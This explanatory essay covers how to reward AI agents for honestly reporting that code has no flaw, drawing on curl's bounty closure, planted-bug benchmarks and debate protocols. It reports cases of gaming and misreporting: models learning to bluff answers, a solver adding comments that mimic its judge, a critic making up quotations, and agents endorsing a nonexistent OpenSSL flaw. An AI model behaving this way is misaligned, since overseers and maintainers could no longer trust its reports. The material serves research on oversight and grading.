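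curl's bug bounty paid people for confirmed vulnerabilities and charged nothing for false ones. The project closed it at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* covers the notice, in which the project wrote that a bounty gives "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'". By then, as Agarwal (2026) notes in *Refute-or-Promote*, AI-generated reports had pushed the share that the project could confirm below 5%.

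Stenberg had tried to deter false reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he said in a talk that he banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. He also asked reporters to declare their use of AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. A penalty works only if the reporter can't escape it, which is an argument for requiring a refundable deposit with each report.

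Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for a check. Agarwal used more than 80 AI agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents endorsed a flaw that did not exist, and all ten agents assigned to review it confirmed it. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker work out an encrypted message by sending OpenSSL many altered copies and learning from its responses which ones decrypted to correctly formatted data.

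The agents had assumed that correct formatting always gives OpenSSL the real key, so its response would differ from the one for bad formatting. This is true only for the original message. An altered copy with the right format gives a wrong key, the next check fails, and the attacker sees the same response. Another agent, which had not seen the discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, confirming that the responses do not differ. Agarwal was not training the agents, but a grader that relied on their agreement would have rewarded their false claim.

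A benchmark that counts only detected flaws would give a perfect score to a tool that flagged everything. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) therefore also counts false alarms. It describes a test on a version of the remote-desktop program FreeRDP that has two known vulnerabilities. A tool got credit for a vulnerability if it flagged at least one of the functions involved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions.

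### Balancing the two rewards

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models on a version of this problem. A model read a short Python function and answered "correct" or "buggy". To earn anything for "buggy", it had to give an input on which the function failed, and a program tested that input. The answer "correct" always earned its reward without a check, which is equivalent to d = 0, where the grader misses every bug.

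Let b be the reward for "correct", r the reward for a working counterexample, and q the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy function, "correct" earns b for certain and "buggy" earns q·r on average. Training should therefore favour the honest answer if

q·r / b > 1

For one model, q was 0.735 before training. If "correct" earned 1, a working counterexample had to earn more than 1.36.

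Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. The model ended up bluffing nearly every time in most runs with a ratio well below 1, but in no run with a ratio above 1. In the logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart afterwards, so the model still held the information but had stopped reporting it.

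Increasing the reward for counterexamples helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called correct functions correct 79% and 78% of the time, about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so only 45% and 52% of the time. An invented bug received no reward, because the program rejected its counterexample, but learning to answer "buggy" on buggy functions also made the models more likely to give that answer on correct ones. When the researchers removed correct functions from training, one model soon called every correct function buggy.

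The workable range for these two models was therefore somewhere between 1 and 3. Each code result comes from a single run. The models also had fewer than four billion parameters, so the range could be quite different for a large model. A developer can still measure q before training, and so at least avoid a reward that favours bluffing from the start.

### Planted flaws

If a developer plants a flaw in a program, the grader knows the right answer, so d is 1 for that flaw. Suppose the grader notices only 20% of missed natural flaws, and 30% of the flawed programs in training have a planted flaw instead. The average d is then

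0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

This makes p·s·d about 0.106, just above the search cost of 0.1. The agent does better to search every program, as long as it cannot tell which ones have planted flaws. If it recognised half of the planted flaws at a glance, it could report those without searching. For the remaining programs, p·s·d would be about 0.07, and the agent would do better not to search.

People find well-made planted bugs hard to recognise. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience judged whether bugs were real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones.

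Some planted flaws are less subtle. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades the realism of its injected bugs from 1 to 5. Bugs graded 1 are open sabotage with a made-up comment to justify it, while those graded 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes, such as using the wrong one of two similar rankings. An agent trained on bugs graded 1 might just learn to look for odd comments. Training also rewards a model each time it recognises a planted flaw, over thousands of attempts, so it could learn to use traces that people overlook. *Beyond Single Bugs* warns that injected code may show sudden changes of style.

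As in error seeding, planted flaws can be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on reviewing code that describes digital circuits. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs but 28 of 504 real ones, which other AI models had introduced when writing the code.

One remedy is to train the agent that plants the bugs as well as the one that fixes them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) rewards the planting agent most when attempts to fix its bugs rarely succeed but do not always fail. This stops the bugs from becoming too easy as the fixing agent improves. But an agent that always receives a broken program gets no practice at deciding that nothing is wrong.

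Training therefore also needs programs without bugs. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, so a score based on bugs alone would have ranked it among the best reviewers. The grader should also require the system to locate the flaw. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

It is hard to be sure that a program has no vulnerabilities. *Beyond Single Bugs* treats its original code as having none and counts any report of one there as a false alarm. In training, this rule would penalize an agent for finding a real vulnerability in that code. A grader can avoid this by accepting any vulnerability the agent demonstrates, whether or not someone planted it.

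### Penalties for flaws that surface later

A missed flaw that escapes the grader may come to light months later. A developer who kept the agent's report could then take back the reward. If 30% of the unnoticed flaws surfaced in time, d would rise from 0.2 to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

which is again just enough to make searching pay.

In practice, the penalty for missing a flaw may arrive too late, because developers often replace a model within months. Six months after the May scan of curl, other searchers had found at least 37 vulnerabilities that the scan missed, but some of these had been in the code for more than 20 years. Developers can avoid the wait by training on old versions of programs whose flaws have since been found, provided the model has not memorised the answers. These flaws also occurred naturally, so the agent cannot spot them by looking for signs of planting.

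A larger penalty can make up for a grader that rarely notices. If a missed flaw that comes to light costs the agent a fine of F as well as the reward, the condition becomes

p·s·d·(1 + F) > c

With d = 0.2, a fine of 1.1 is enough.

A severe penalty for wrong answers can teach an agent to avoid committing to an answer. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs on school mathematics problems, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer received a penalty. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but when the penalty was about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems, although it could have solved many more. An AI security reviewer trained this way might truthfully but uselessly write "I cannot rule out a flaw" about every program.

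### Records and certificates

When an absence has a certificate, the grader can check it, and a false claim earns no reward. Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles of this kind. Suppose A and B are given, and the rules are that A and B together yield C and that E yields D. The list A, B, C proves that D doesn't follow, because a program can check that no rule adds anything to the list and that D is not on it.

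When the researchers rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models gave the honest answer throughout training on 90% to 99.5% of the puzzles where the goal did not follow. The models bluffed only when the researchers also rewarded unproved claims that the goal did follow. If certificates are available, a developer should not reward answers without them.

Most searches end without a proof of absence, but the agent can still submit a record of what it examined. The reward should not depend on the record's length, because an agent could lengthen it by opening every file without analysing any. The May scan of curl shows that even a detailed record can contain wrong judgements.

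A record gives the grader specific statements to check. Nobody can review 178,000 lines of C in an hour, but a grader might check ten statements such as "curl compares all seven of these settings". If 20% of the statements in a record are false, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one. If only one statement in 1,000 is false, the chance is 1%. Spot checks can therefore discourage careless work, but will usually miss a single error.

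A grader can also reward the reasons behind a verdict. *VULPO* (2025) trains a model on code before and after a security fix. The model loses 1 point if it misses the vulnerability in the old version or reports it in the new one. If it correctly judges the new version safe, its reward also depends on how well it explains what the added code prevents. This method rewards a report of absence only if the model can give a reason for it, but it covers only the absence of one known flaw, and the grader has no comparable explanation for a program that has never needed a fix.

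### Paying an opponent

A grader that checks statements at random spends most of its time on true ones. A developer could instead reward a second agent for any counterexample it finds to the first agent's report. If the second agent finds 80% of the flaws that the first agent misses, d is 0.8 and the first agent gains by searching.

The opponent also needs a reason to search. Suppose its search costs 0.1 too. If the first agent never searches, a flaw remains in 30% of the programs it calls clean, so a bounty of 1 brings the opponent 0.24 on average. If the first agent searches carefully, a flaw remains in only about 8%. The same bounty then brings about 0.06, which is less than the search costs, so the opponent does better to stop. Once the opponent stops, the first agent has no reason to search either.

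A bounty above about 1.6 would keep the opponent searching even against a careful agent. Planted flaws would also keep it searching, because they give it something to find. Either way, the bounty should require a demonstration, such as an input that makes the program fail, because a bounty for persuasive descriptions would have the same problem as curl's.

### Debate

*Debate* is a more developed version of this arrangement. One AI system claims that a program has no flaw, an opponent names a flaw, and a judge checks only that flaw, so the judge doesn't have to understand the whole program.

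*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a debate could go. The opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The opponent then disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number.

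In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. By only checking witnesses, the same judge could settle questions in NP. PSPACE also includes the claims of absence in coNP. For example, if one system falsely claims that no setting of the variables makes a formula true, its opponent can refute the claim by naming a setting that does.

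The theorem requires perfect play, so the opponent always finds a witness if one exists (a sensitivity of 1 in the model). The debaters also have to know what will convince the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that if both know exactly how the judge verifies arguments, the first debater's best strategy is always to propose the true answer. It then studies the harder case in which they have to learn how the judge verifies arguments.

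#### Errors that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many difficult parts that the opponent can't find a false one. Suppose the debater claims that a certain 600-digit number has no divisors except 1 and itself, and divides the claim into 1,000 parts, each stating that there is no such divisor in a certain range. A quick test can show that the number has other divisors without revealing them. The opponent then knows that at least one part is false but has no practical way to tell which. If the rules require the opponent to name a false part, the dishonest debater will probably win.

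Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose on its own in earlier experiments. Their solution changes who has to locate the error. A *prover* divides the claim into parts, and an *estimator* gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins.

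In the example, the estimator can give each part a probability of about 99.9%, which is consistent with one of the 1,000 parts being false. The prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it cannot show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly affect the conclusion. The version published in July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

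The stability condition may exclude many claims of absence. "None of these 1,000 functions has a flaw" is true only if every function is flawless. Lowering the probability that each one is flawless from 100% to 99.9% leaves room for one flaw, which would make the claim false. The prover would need overlapping evidence, such as tests that cover the same behaviour in several ways, so that the conclusion does not depend on certainty about every function. Without such evidence, the method rejects even a true claim, though in a security review this is usually safer than accepting a false one.

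### What critics do in practice

The experiments so far test simpler versions of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide if an answer is right. The experiments used programming problems and visual puzzles and did not train any of the models. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with the critic than when it heard only the answer's author. In those three, the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points.

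In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic present, these judges also checked much less themselves and took its objection as evidence in itself. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from that of the models' general ability.

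In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to set the training reward. One copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model that stayed fixed during training judged whether the answers were right. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic got 1 − r.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It added comments written to look like the judge's, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, and the solver's accuracy also held up better as training continued.

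Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to. Conceding earned it almost no reward, while an objection could still sway the judge. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time.

To assess a claim of absence, a judge needs to know when the critic has found nothing, and a critic that always objects never provides this information. Penalizing the critic for false objections should encourage it to stay silent when it has found nothing, but early experiments that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

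Kenton and colleagues' judge also had to decide whether the whole answer was right, whereas the judge in the debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe checks one narrow point. A judge that could test that point would probably be much harder to fool.

### The opponent's silence

If an honest opponent finds no flaw, the judge has only another search that found nothing. In the model, a program that a careful agent calls clean still has about an 8% chance of containing a flaw. If an opponent that would detect 80% of the remaining flaws also finds none, the probability falls to about 1.7%. If the opponent tends to miss the same flaws as the agent, the probability hardly falls. A third agent could check the opponent, but if it reported no problem, the judge would again have to ask whether it had missed one.

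AI models often share blind spots. Agarwal cites work by Kim and colleagues in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In Agarwal's own campaign, reviewers unanimously but wrongly rejected a suspected flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent given the different task of finding other ways to trigger the flaw did so with 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

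The whole procedure discarded about 79% of some 171 suspected flaws, but Agarwal did not measure how many of those it discarded were real. Planting real flaws among the suspects would give an estimate and show how much weight to give the reviewers' failure to report a flaw. Only a certificate or a complete check removes the need for further checking. Without one, someone has to decide that the remaining probability of a missed flaw is low enough.

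#### When an error counts as a rejection

A broken checking system can also appear to reject everything. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built a system to search for proofs about an open problem in error-correcting codes. Three AI models checked each claimed proof, and all three had to approve it. The system recorded a model's error or unreadable answer as "not approved".

The system checked 12 claimed proofs and approved none. In 10 cases, one of the three models returned an error or an unreadable answer, so the system could not have approved even a correct proof. It reported no fault, and the results looked like unanimous rejections.

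Requiring only one approval would not have been safe either. In three cases, one model approved a supposed solution that another rejected, so a system that relied on the first model alone would have announced all three as solutions to an open problem. No expert has checked those three attempts, and 12 cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The rejections also affected later work, because the system collected useful statements from reviews as well as proofs. Of the 93 statements it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One corrected a faulty calculation, but the system stored it as an established result, so later attempts could retrieve it with no indication of what it had corrected.

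Using such a checker as a training reward would give the agent almost no reason to work carefully. Suppose the checker fails in 10 of 12 cases, whatever the agent does, and gives no reward when it fails. Even if it detects 80% of missed flaws when it works, the average gain from searching falls from 0.192 to 0.032, well below the 0.1 needed to make searching worthwhile.

Xu and colleagues recommend recording errors separately from rejections. A positive control would also have exposed the flaw. If they had regularly submitted a correct proof of a solved problem, the system would have rejected it whenever one of the models failed.
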